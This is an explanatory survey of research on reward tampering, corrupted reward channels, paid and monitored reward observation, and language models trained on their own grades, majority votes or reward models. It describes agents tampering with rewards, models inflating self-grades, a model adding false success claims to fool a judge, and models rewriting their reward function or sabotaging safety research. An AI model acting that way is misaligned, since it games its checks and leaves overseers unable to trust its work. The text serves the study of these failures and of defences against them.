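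Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must be able to read the agent's beliefs. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old notation would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have reason to keep an outdated model, just as it would have reason to keep an outdated reward function. An agent that ignores future changes has no such reason, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model has no direct effect on the world.

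Even then, the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. They do in the grid, where the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fake diamonds later. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent could use belief-based rewards and also ignore future changes to its reward function. Under their assumptions, such an agent would gain nothing from tampering with the reward function or its inputs. The designer would still have to choose a good reward function.

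### Corrupted rewards and second opinions

An agent may care only about the true reward and still have no way to tell which of its readings are false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this problem by giving every state a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. In some states, a fault makes the two differ. Standing in the shower, for example, might short-circuit a house robot's sensor and produce the maximum reading.

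If any pattern of faults is possible, no agent can do well in every case. Each possible world has a mirror image in which the true rewards are flipped, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, but different faults produce the same readings. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its gains in one are losses in the other. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the shower is worthless and its reading false, or the shower reading is correct and the reading for baking cakes is false. The paper proves that every agent's worst-case loss, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half of the largest loss any agent could suffer.

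Limiting the number of faults doesn't solve the problem. In one set of worlds, only two states have false readings, most states have fairly high true rewards, and the agent can move freely and stay anywhere. After exploring, it settles in whichever state it thinks best. In one of the possible worlds, that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the worst reading has the highest. With ten states, the agent can lose 0.9 per step indefinitely. This result applies to an agent that maximises observed reward and, for almost any initial beliefs, to one that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward. Trying to maximise true reward is therefore not enough without independent evidence of what it is.

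An agent can get evidence about a state's true reward by judging that state from a different one. Suppose two rooms each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room distorts what the agent sees while inside it. If the agent can judge each room only from within, and sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If it can judge both rooms from either one, and each time sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other values would require both rooms to distort its view.

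If at most q states distort readings, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can judge from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With two faulty states, readings from five states are enough, because at least three will be correct. The proof assumes that distortion depends on the agent's state and that most states give correct readings. A majority vote among the readings would fail if a human evaluator made the same mistake in every state, just as comparing surveyors' reports would fail if they had all copied last year's figure.

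The 2017 paper also considers an agent that picks at random from many options that look good, a method called quantilisation. If 50 states have high readings and two of those readings are false, a random choice lands on a false one 4% of the time. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest reading may land on a false one every time.

### Asking about a different action

In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues applied the idea of a second viewpoint to training. Under their method, decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks the user to rate the other. In ordinary training, the agent receives feedback on the action it takes.

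Suppose an agent chooses between working and tampering with equal probability. The user would rate working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds 5 to both average ratings. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

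The method also works when tampering replaces every rating with 10. The averages are then 5.5 for working and 5 for tampering, so the agent still learns to work, but more slowly. The method fails if the agent can tamper selectively. If tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, the averages become 1 for working and 5 for tampering.

The user must also rate actions by their long-term effects, because the agent seeks approval for each action separately and doesn't add up later rewards. Uesato and colleagues proved that their method gives the right incentives for a broad class of distortions, and reported that it worked in simulated 3D worlds where agents could interfere with their feedback. The method protects an existing measure by ensuring that the agent gains nothing from distorting it, but gives the agent no special reason to make feedback more precise.

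### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

Much of this theory treats the agent as a reward maximiser. Alex Turner objected in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not be one. Reward only strengthens the computations that led to it, so an agent trained to bring diamonds to a goal area may come to pursue diamonds, or merely acquire habits that usually get them there, without any aim that concerns reward.

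On this view, if an agent has never stepped on a switch, training has never reinforced stepping on one. If the agent pursues diamonds and can foresee that stepping on switches would train it to pursue switches instead, it has a reason to avoid them. Similarly, a person may refuse an addictive drug even though they know it would feel good.

This argument is weakest where agents tamper by accident early in training. An untrained agent in the grid moves more or less at random and will soon step on a switch. The higher reward makes it more likely to step there again, whether or not it understands why. A language model that grades its own work will likewise give some high grades by chance, and training can reinforce this even if the model never tries to exploit the grading.

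Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, published an opposing argument in the same month as Turner's essay. She argued that human raters make systematic mistakes, and that whenever they do, a model that works out what they will reward scores higher than one that tries to do what they want. Training would therefore favour the first model, even if nobody intended it. Her argument assumes that training would produce such a model and that the mistakes are common enough to matter. Experimenters have since tested language models directly for reward-seeking.

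The objection is also weaker for programs that choose their actions by searching for the highest predicted reward, since these are built to pursue reward. Everitt and colleagues define their agents as programs of this kind. They make claims only about the incentives that a training objective creates, and leave aside whether a trained network might pursue something else.

Turner's point also applies to the protective designs. If a trained agent doesn't pursue its official objective, removing the gain from tampering doesn't guarantee that it will leave the switches alone, and training a network on a direct learner's objective doesn't guarantee that the network will visit the user. But if tampering brings no extra reward during training, reward can't strengthen the tendency to tamper, whatever the agent has come to pursue.

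## Simulated agents that pay to see their reward

In the tampering models, the agent receives readings whether or not it asks for them. In another group of models, the agent has to pay for each look at its reward, much as the clinic pays for a survey. It can't falsify what it sees, so it only has to decide whether a look is worth paying for.

### Paying for each look

In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses at every step both an action and whether to see the reward for it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patients' outcomes and expensive medical tests reveal them. Let r_t be the reward at step t and c the price of a look, and let q_t be 1 if the agent looks and 0 if it doesn't. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

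Σ (r_t − c·q_t).

The reward counts toward the total even when q_t is 0, just as a patient who recovers has recovered whether or not anybody runs the test. Observing the reward never adds to the total directly, so it is worthwhile only if what the agent learns improves its later choices enough to raise its later rewards by more than c.

Suppose a program has to pick one of two treatments for each patient, and each test of a treatment subtracts 0.5 from its total reward. A hundred tests would show which treatment is better, and knowing this would add 0.1 on average for every later patient. If 1,000 patients are still to come, the tests add 100 and subtract 50. If only 400 are, they add 40 and aren't worth running. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best plan is to test for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a test has the same knowledge at the next step and less time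 left to use what it might learn.

A program that values one test at a time will stop too early. A single result seldom changes which treatment looks better, so each test seems worthless even when a hundred of them would be worth their cost. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that estimates how many tests it would take to change which treatment the agent prefers, then compares their total cost with the expected loss from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with costs of 2 and 50 per test, the rule never quite beat the best alternative but was more robust to differences in cost.

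An ordinary learner that can't tell two nearly equal treatments apart loses little by trying the slightly worse one, but an agent that must give up c each time it looks at its reward loses that amount however small the difference between the treatments. Over n rounds, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

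Some rewards are never worth paying to see because the agent will collect them whatever it does. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing that position's value can't help a player choose a move. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a ten-state path that forks only near its end. Methods that estimated the value of each look did better on this path because they didn't pay to see the unavoidable rewards. On a chain of ten states, those methods looked too often and did worse than others. When looking cost a lot, an agent that never looked did remarkably well on the chain.

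### A monitor that may show nothing

Often an agent can't see its reward just by paying a fee. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) imagine a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors in some of the rooms. If it spills water while the owner is out, nobody scolds it, but the spill is just as bad. The robot may have to move to a room with a sensor or wait until the owner is home to find out how it is doing.

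Their model adds a monitor with its own states, such as on and off, and its own rewards and charges. If r_t is the reward for the task and m_t is the monitor's reward or charge, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^(t−1)·(r_t + m_t),

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent sees m_t, but in place of r_t it sees whatever the monitor shows, which may be the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reward visible". Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which a look always works and always costs the same.

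### Two coins and a button

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show why such agents may never learn. A small coin lies at the left end and a large one at the right, and the agent starts next to the small coin. It can't see what a coin is worth when it collects one unless it has first paid to press a button that switches the monitor on.

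Suppose the corridor has ten cells, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, pressing the button subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward, and γ is 0.99. The small coin takes one move to collect and is worth 0.1. The large one takes eight moves and is worth about 0.93 after discounting. An agent that has already learned this walks right without pressing the button, because pressing it would subtract 0.2 and change nothing else.

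An agent that doesn't know the coins' values should press it. If the agent knows only that one coin is large and the other small, and each is equally likely to be the large one, it will take the nearer coin and expect 0.55. Once it knows which is which, it can expect about 0.97 each time it plays. One press reveals both values, so pressing raises the agent's expected total reward if it will play even once more.

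Many learning programs explore optimistically. They start with a high estimate for everything they haven't tried and lower each estimate when the result falls short of it. This works well in the corridor if all rewards are visible. The agent takes the small coin, sees a reward of 0.1, lowers its estimate and tries the other end.

Optimism fails when the agent must press a button to see its reward. The agent starts by assuming that both coins are worth 1, so it values the near one at 1 and the far one at 0.93. Pressing the button first would take 0.2 off either, so it takes the near coin, which is the small one, without pressing. It sees no reward, so its estimate stays at 1 and it does the same in every later round. Another common method, choosing a plausible set of coin values at random and acting on it, fails for a similar reason, because an agent that knew the coins' values would not press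 the button, whatever those values were.

Estimating the missing reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent has to see some rewards before it can estimate well. More feedback elsewhere also doesn't solve it. Parisi and colleagues consider a corridor where every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties soonest.

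Their solution, directed exploration, separates the decision to explore from any estimate of reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, including with the monitor on and off. It picks the least-tried combination as its goal and computes

log t / (number of times it has tried the goal),

where t is the number of steps so far. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action it currently thinks best. A second set of estimates, trained on a signal that the agent can always see (whether it has reached the goal), tells it how to get there quickly. Sooner or later the least-tried combination involves the button, so the agent presses it even though pressing looks like a waste. Because log t grows slowly, exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

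### Results in small worlds

Parisi and colleagues tested the method in eight small worlds, among them a 20-cell corridor and River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward. In one set of runs the agent could always see its reward. In the others it faced one of five monitors:

- one that hid half of all non-zero rewards at random
- one that the agent could ask for a charge of 0.2
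- one with a button
- four experts, only one of whom was available at a time
- one that showed rewards only after a correct sequence of paid actions.

The experiments compared directed exploration with five other methods: pure optimism, two methods that add a bonus for rarely tried actions, one that gives the agent a small extra reward for novelty, and simple random exploration. Over 100 runs of each, only directed exploration usually found the best policy under every monitor. Its advantage was smallest in River Swim, where it wasn't significantly better than the others.

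These scores measure what the agent had learned but leave out the charges it ran up while learning, so they don't show whether the learning was worth those charges. Parisi and colleagues regularly paused training and scored the policy the agent then estimated to be best, with exploration turned off. On an empty six-by-six grid with the monitor that charges 0.2, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps and paid about 1,500 in charges. The large coin is worth 1, so the agent would need more than 1,500 further rounds to earn that back. At the threshold they used, the agent was still exploring when training ended.

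Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a later method that observes rewards more selectively. The agent builds a model of both the world and the monitor. In some rounds it tries only to see rewards it hasn't yet seen, and these rounds become rarer over time. In the other rounds it pursues reward and assumes the worst about anything whose reward it has never seen. On the same 48 combinations of world and monitoring arrangement, this method did better than directed exploration on 43 and about equally well on the other five, although Kazemipour and colleagues tuned its settings by hand for each world.

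They also built a grid in which some cells carry a penalty of 10 that no monitor ever shows. The new agent learned to avoid these cells, while the directed explorer kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial guess. Kazemipour and colleagues note that a pessimistic initial guess would have fixed this. But the explorer would then also avoid such cells if they held a reward instead of a penalty.

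In a harder version, the monitor showed the reward only 5% of the time when switched on. The agent still learned the best cautious policy, but more slowly. Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of poor steps. The bound is inversely proportional to the lowest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times higher at 5% than at 100%. The agent needed about 30% fewer steps when it was told in advance how the monitor worked.

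### Measuring a world that changes

An agent may also have to pay to see the state of the world, such as its own position. In 2020, Colin Bellinger and colleagues trained such agents to maximise reward minus the cost of observation. As training went on, the agents relied less on measurements and more on their own estimates of the state.

How far this can go depends on how quickly the estimates go out of date. Suppose an agent tracks a quantity that moves at random, with variance σ² per step, and loses the square of its error at each step. A measurement costs c and is exact. If the agent measures every τ steps, its average loss per step is

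σ²·(τ − 1)/2 + c/τ,

which is lowest at τ = √(2c)/σ. With σ² at 1 and a price of 8, the agent should measure every four steps. At a price of 32, it should measure every eight. Quadrupling the price halves the number of measurements but never brings it to zero.

The advice to look for a while and then stop for good therefore applies only when rewards don't change. Krueger and colleagues assume fixed rewards, and so do Parisi and colleagues in their corridor. If the better treatment could change from year to year, the program would have to keep running some tests.

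### Rewards that count only when somebody records them

With the button monitor, the best policy in the experiments includes switching the monitor off if it is on at the start, which avoids the charge for monitoring. An observer might think the agent is evading supervision, but it gains nothing by hiding, because every reward counts whether or not the monitor shows it.

Most payment schemes follow a different accounting rule, under which only recorded results count. In the notation used earlier, the agent's total becomes

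Σ q_t·(r_t − c).

The agent now gains by looking whenever the expected reward exceeds c, even if it learns nothing from the look. It never gains by looking at a bad result, so it seeks favourable records, as a clinic does when it files only its good results. The table compares the two rules for agents that already know the rewards, using the corridor's coins and a plant-watering robot that earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. In both cases, c is 0.2.

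| Situation | Reward counts whether or not anyone sees it | Reward counts only when recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Large coin | Never presses the button, gets 0.93 | Presses it every time, gets 0.73 |
| Dry plant | Waters it unwatched, gets 1 | Asks to be watched, gets 0.8 |
| Wet plant watered by mistake | Loses 1 | Stays unwatched, loses nothing |

A designer can switch from the first rule to the second by accident. A training program needs a number at every step, so when the monitor shows nothing, somebody has to decide what to enter. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) compared three ways of handling these steps in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, using the watering robot in a simulated room with eight plants. One version of the robot filled in the missing rewards with predictions from a neural network trained on the visible ones. Another entered zero, and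 the third left those steps out of its training.

The robot that predicted missing rewards soon stopped asking to be watched and came close to the best possible score. The robot that entered zero for them never stopped asking, and the one that skipped unseen steps ended up asking only when it watered. All three used the same kind of learner in the same room, so this is good evidence that how an agent treats missing rewards can determine whether it keeps paying for measurement. It is weaker evidence for selective recording, because the arithmetic in the table implies that the robot that entered zero should have asked only when it was about to water a dry plant, but it asked on steps where it had nothing to gain.

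### Guessing where nobody can look

Prediction can also replace measurement where measurement is impossible. In a second experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room and had no way to ask to see the others. It watered plants about equally well in both halves, because plants look much the same everywhere and it could predict the rewards it didn't see.

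They then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carries an unseen penalty of 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, and nothing in its experience could correct the mistake. Its prediction error was more than two billion times larger for unseen rewards than for seen ones. The penalties are small, and the ratio is so large mainly because the robot's error on the seen rewards was almost zero. But its accuracy where rewards are visible was still no guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

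As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 separate predictors and had the robot plan for the most pessimistic prediction from a random sample of them. The robot became cautious where the predictors disagreed. It watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often as before but still watered the ordinary plants. An agent could also use this disagreement to decide where a look would be most useful, though this robot couldn't ask for one.

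### A monitor that never lies

All the learning guarantees for monitored agents depend on the assumption of what Parisi and colleagues call a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. Kazemipour and colleagues adopt this assumption to rule out cases such as a monitor that always shows zero, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave false rewards to future work. The agents can choose whether and when to look, and can look repeatedly to average out chance variation, but they cannot bias a reading.

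If a monitor could give false reward signals, an agent that checked it only at first could miss the error. Suppose the monitor in the corridor showed 1 for the small coin and 0.1 for the large one. An agent that trusted it would learn the wrong values, decide that it had learned enough and switch the monitor off. It would then collect the small coin indefinitely, even if somebody later repaired the monitor.

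## Training experiments in which language models grade themselves

The simulated agents could choose whether to look at their reward, but they couldn't change what they saw. A language model that grades its own work can give itself any grade. If the grade is also the reward, training should push the grade up regardless of the work's quality. Africa and Ting proved a version of this claim and tested it on two small models.

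### Why the top grade wins

The proof covers any agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on what a measuring process reports. Africa and Ting assume that one action, available in every situation, always produces a report of 1, and that honest work produces an average report of at most r < 1.

An agent that manipulates the report at every step collects 1, then γ, then γ² and so on, where γ again discounts later rewards. The total is 1/(1 − γ), and no agent can do better. An agent that works honestly for one step collects at most r now and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Manipulation therefore beats honest work by at least

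1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

If honest work earns 0.2, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.8, however much weight it gives to the future.

For a self-grading model, manipulation means giving itself a grade of 1. It then gets the same reward whether its summary is excellent or terrible. The proof therefore implies that grades will rise, but it doesn't show whether the work will get worse.

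### One self-grade, two rewards

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

In the control version, the model gave no grade and its reward was the external score. In the "honest" version, the model graded itself, but its reward was still the external score. In the "selfgrade" version, the model's grade was its reward. The "honest" and "selfgrade" versions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of tying the reward to the grade.

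When Llama's own grades determined its reward on summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade.

If the honest version's summaries also scored about 0.20, its average grade was about 0.75. Making the grade the reward would then have raised grades by roughly 0.2 and lowered the external score by roughly 0.15. The 0.55 gap between the honest version's grade and its ROUGE score is harder to interpret. Two good summaries of an article may share few words, so a model that gives a decent summary 0.75 isn't necessarily overrating it by the full gap. This mismatch of scales affects both versions, so the difference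 between their gaps is more informative than either gap alone.

On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation was close to zero or negative when the reward ignored the grade. When the grade was the reward, inflation reached about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. A simpler explanation may be that grades can't exceed 1, which limits inflation to 1 minus the true score. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can therefore inflate its grades by only 0.20.

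Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting think capable models may treat good work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct sums earned no extra reward in this version of the experiment. Perhaps Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and kept answering correctly because the training didn't penalise it for doing so.

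The experiment involved two modest-sized models, three simple tasks and a form of manipulation that takes no skill to find. Africa and Ting don't say how often they repeated each run. Their results are good evidence that tying reward to a self-grade inflates the grade in models like these, but little evidence about whether larger models would avoid inflating their grades or find subtler ways to exploit the reward. Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades even when its reward doesn't depend on them, for example if it expected high grades to affect whether people deploy it.

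### Rewarding agreement with oneself

A less direct form of self-grading uses the model's majority vote as the answer key. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This method needs no human labels, and it works for a while because a model's most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this reward drives the model's most likely answer to a question towards certainty, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 60% of the time. On the other half, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 40%. If training makes the most common answer to every question certain, accuracy rises to 100% on the first half and falls to zero on the rest.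 The average rises to 50% without the model learning any new answers, and further training by voting on these questions cannot raise it any more.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, using 32 answers to each of 16 problems at every step. With two sets of training problems, the model's best accuracy on unseen competition problems was about double the original model's and roughly matched that of a model trained with true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy was similar to that of the model trained with true answers for the first 400 to 600 steps. It then collapsed, while the model trained with true answers kept improving.

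The reward from the vote jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is the uninformative equilibrium of peer prediction, in which every surveyor says "above". Subtracting agreement across different questions, as Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed for surveyors, would remove the reward for giving one answer to everything. But it would still reward a model for settling on a different wrong answer to each question.

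Shafayat and colleagues found that an outdated answer key was safer. They recorded the original model's majority answers once, before training, and rewarded the model for matching them. Training was much more stable than with votes that the model kept updating, and accuracy was about as good. The old key contained all of the original model's mistakes, but the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the key. Setting aside 1% of the problems with true answers also helped, because accuracy on them showed when to stop training.

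In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding models for certainty about their own wording led to collapse in every setting.

In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers in a fixed key with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the key was wrong, though Llama models did worse once half of it was. The two tests used different amounts of data, so they aren't directly comparable, but their results fit Shafayat and colleagues' finding that a bad fixed key can do less harm than one the model can change.

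The original model also affects the results. A small Llama model that had failed under majority voting began to benefit from it after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that models derive from their own outputs. Accuracy rose and then fell under all of them, and the timing depended more on the original model than on engineering choices. Such rewards work when the model's initial confidence tends to match correctness.

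Designers can try to keep a model's answers varied by adding a bonus for rare ones. GRPO, a common training method, divides the rewards for a group of answers by their standard deviation. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a fixed bonus prevents collapse if designers add it before this division, but not if they add it afterwards. This is probably because the division enlarges the penalty for disagreeing with the majority when few answers disagree. If half the answers agree with the majority, a dissenting answer ends up 1 below average after the division, but if 99% agree, it ends up about 10 below. A fixed bonus added afterwards is then too small to offset the penalty. Even a bonus that prevents collapse only preserves variety, so the model may still favour a wrong answer.

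### Judging one's own answers

A model can also judge its answers one at a time. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems and judge its answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

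In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. The judge's tendency to overrate answers hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflation therefore came from training against the judge, not from the training method itself.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou had restricted the model to a format that suppressed its reasoning. As with Africa and Ting's grades, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. When the model could reason first, it got about 84% of the problems right before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

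Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Models from other developers also accepted the wrong answers, and after training, a panel that required unanimous approval from three model families still accepted 55% of them. The judges were all responding to how plausible an answer looked, so their agreement was weak evidence that it was correct.

The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer while checking it. When Zhou required the judge to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. Using this method as the training reward also prevented the inflation. However, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the model had got wrong. A judge that couldn't solve them would also reject many correct answers, so the method is least useful for work that the judge can't do itself.

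A few correct answers may be enough to keep a model accurate when it trains on its own grades. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained this way eventually became less accurate while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that had to predict how software would respond learned to add claims that the operation had succeeded, which raised its score from a judge model. The developers tied part of the reward to a fixed check that these claims couldn't affect.

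Self-judgement can become more accurate when it contributes only a small part of the reward. The agent in *StraTA* (2026) earned most of its reward from the outcome of its task and a little from its own judgement of which steps had gone wrong. Over 50 training steps, the accuracy of these judgements rose from 73% to 90%, as measured by another model. The small weight may explain why they didn't deteriorate, but testing this would require varying the weight.

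### Graders that go out of date

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The chatbot is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model may become outdated even if people's preferences stay the same, because it learned from responses the chatbot gave before training and now has to score new kinds of responses. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the scores it gives to responses, but their true quality improves only for a while and then often declines.

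In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much it helps to update the reward model regularly. To avoid paying people for every comparison, they used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. The reward model had 70 million parameters, and the chatbot had 410 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the chatbot's latest responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and trained the chatbot for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

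In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the chatbot had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained between the reward model's scores and the true ones.

The best version trained the reward model on the comparisons from every round, so by the end it had four times as much data as at the start. Part of its advantage may have come from the extra data. But Wolf and colleagues also prevented the collapse when they used only the latest comparisons, which kept the amount of data the same, so how recent the comparisons were also mattered.

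Updating the grader didn't always repair a chatbot that had already exploited it. The results above come from versions that restarted the chatbot from its original state in each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest chatbot, it didn't recover, and its average true score was still zero or below in the third and fourth rounds.

A fixed key was safer for mathematics, but a fixed reward model became less accurate. The correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't change, so the old key could check new solutions as well as earlier ones. A reward model has to judge whole responses, including kinds it has never seen. Another difference is that the mathematics model changed its own key as it trained, whereas the reward model was updated with new comparisons from an outside judge.

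In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the researchers decided when to update the reward model, and the chatbot could not request or delay an update. The results therefore show the value of an update to the designer, but not whether a chatbot would seek one. A chatbot that had learned to exploit the old reward model would receive less reward after a correction.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

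A self-report can also help determine the reward without encouraging inflation, if the designer scores it against the truth. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence, q, that the answer was correct. The reward was

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is the penalty in the quadratic score, so for any given answer the model does best to report its true chance of being right.

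If that chance is p and the model reports it honestly, its expected reward is p². An answer that is 80% likely to be correct earns 0.64 on average, and one that is 50% likely earns 0.25. The model therefore has reason to choose the answer most likely to be correct. Distinguishing its doubtful answers from its likely ones also raises its average reward. If half of its answers have an 80% chance of being correct and the rest a 20% chance, the gain is 0.09, as much as the survey added for the clinic under the quadratic score.

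Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. The logarithmic score creates the same problem even with a reward of 1 for correct answers. A model that reports its 50% chance of being right would expect to gain 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 on the score, a total of −0.19, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their design avoids this problem, and that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score if designers give correctness enough weight.

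The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To vary the uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They compared this model with one trained for correctness alone. The table also gives results on six other question sets that neither model had trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

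| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, using the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the original model's error, while training for correctness alone made the error slightly worse. The remaining error of 21 points is still large. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in several answers to the same question, although only one could be right.

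Training on mathematics gave similar results. Calibration error on mathematics problems was 0.26 under the correctness reward and 0.10 with the Brier score, at almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, the error was 0.49 and 0.25 respectively. Training first on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty lowered the error on unfamiliar tasks further, to 0.18, but also lowered accuracy on them from 51% to 44%.

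The model trained with the Brier score also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could explain part of the improvement. To test this, Damani and colleagues asked the model trained for correctness alone to write the same kind of analysis. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the model trained with the Brier score, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

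The contrast with Africa and Ting's experiment fits the theory of paying for accuracy. Their "honest" version removed the reward for inflating grades but added none for correcting them, and a large gap remained on summaries. Damani and colleagues penalized inaccurate confidence, and the model's confidence became much more accurate on the training task. However, their method needs a true answer to every training question, which designers who rely on self-grading often lack.

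### Whether models come to care about the grader

All these experiments changed what models did, but if Turner is right, reward may only have reinforced habits. Whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader affects what it does when the grader is absent, or when the model is wrong about what the grader rewards.

Early experiments studied how cheating spreads. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. The models then rewrote their own reward function a small fraction of the time in a setting they hadn't trained on. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks used in the company's training also misbehaved elsewhere, including by sabotaging safety research. These results show that cheating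 can generalise, but a spreading habit or a concern with the grader could explain them equally well.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models in its training environment visibly exploited the evaluator only once direct questioning also showed that they had learned to predict what it would accept. This is a correlation, and a model can know what an evaluator accepts without acting on it.

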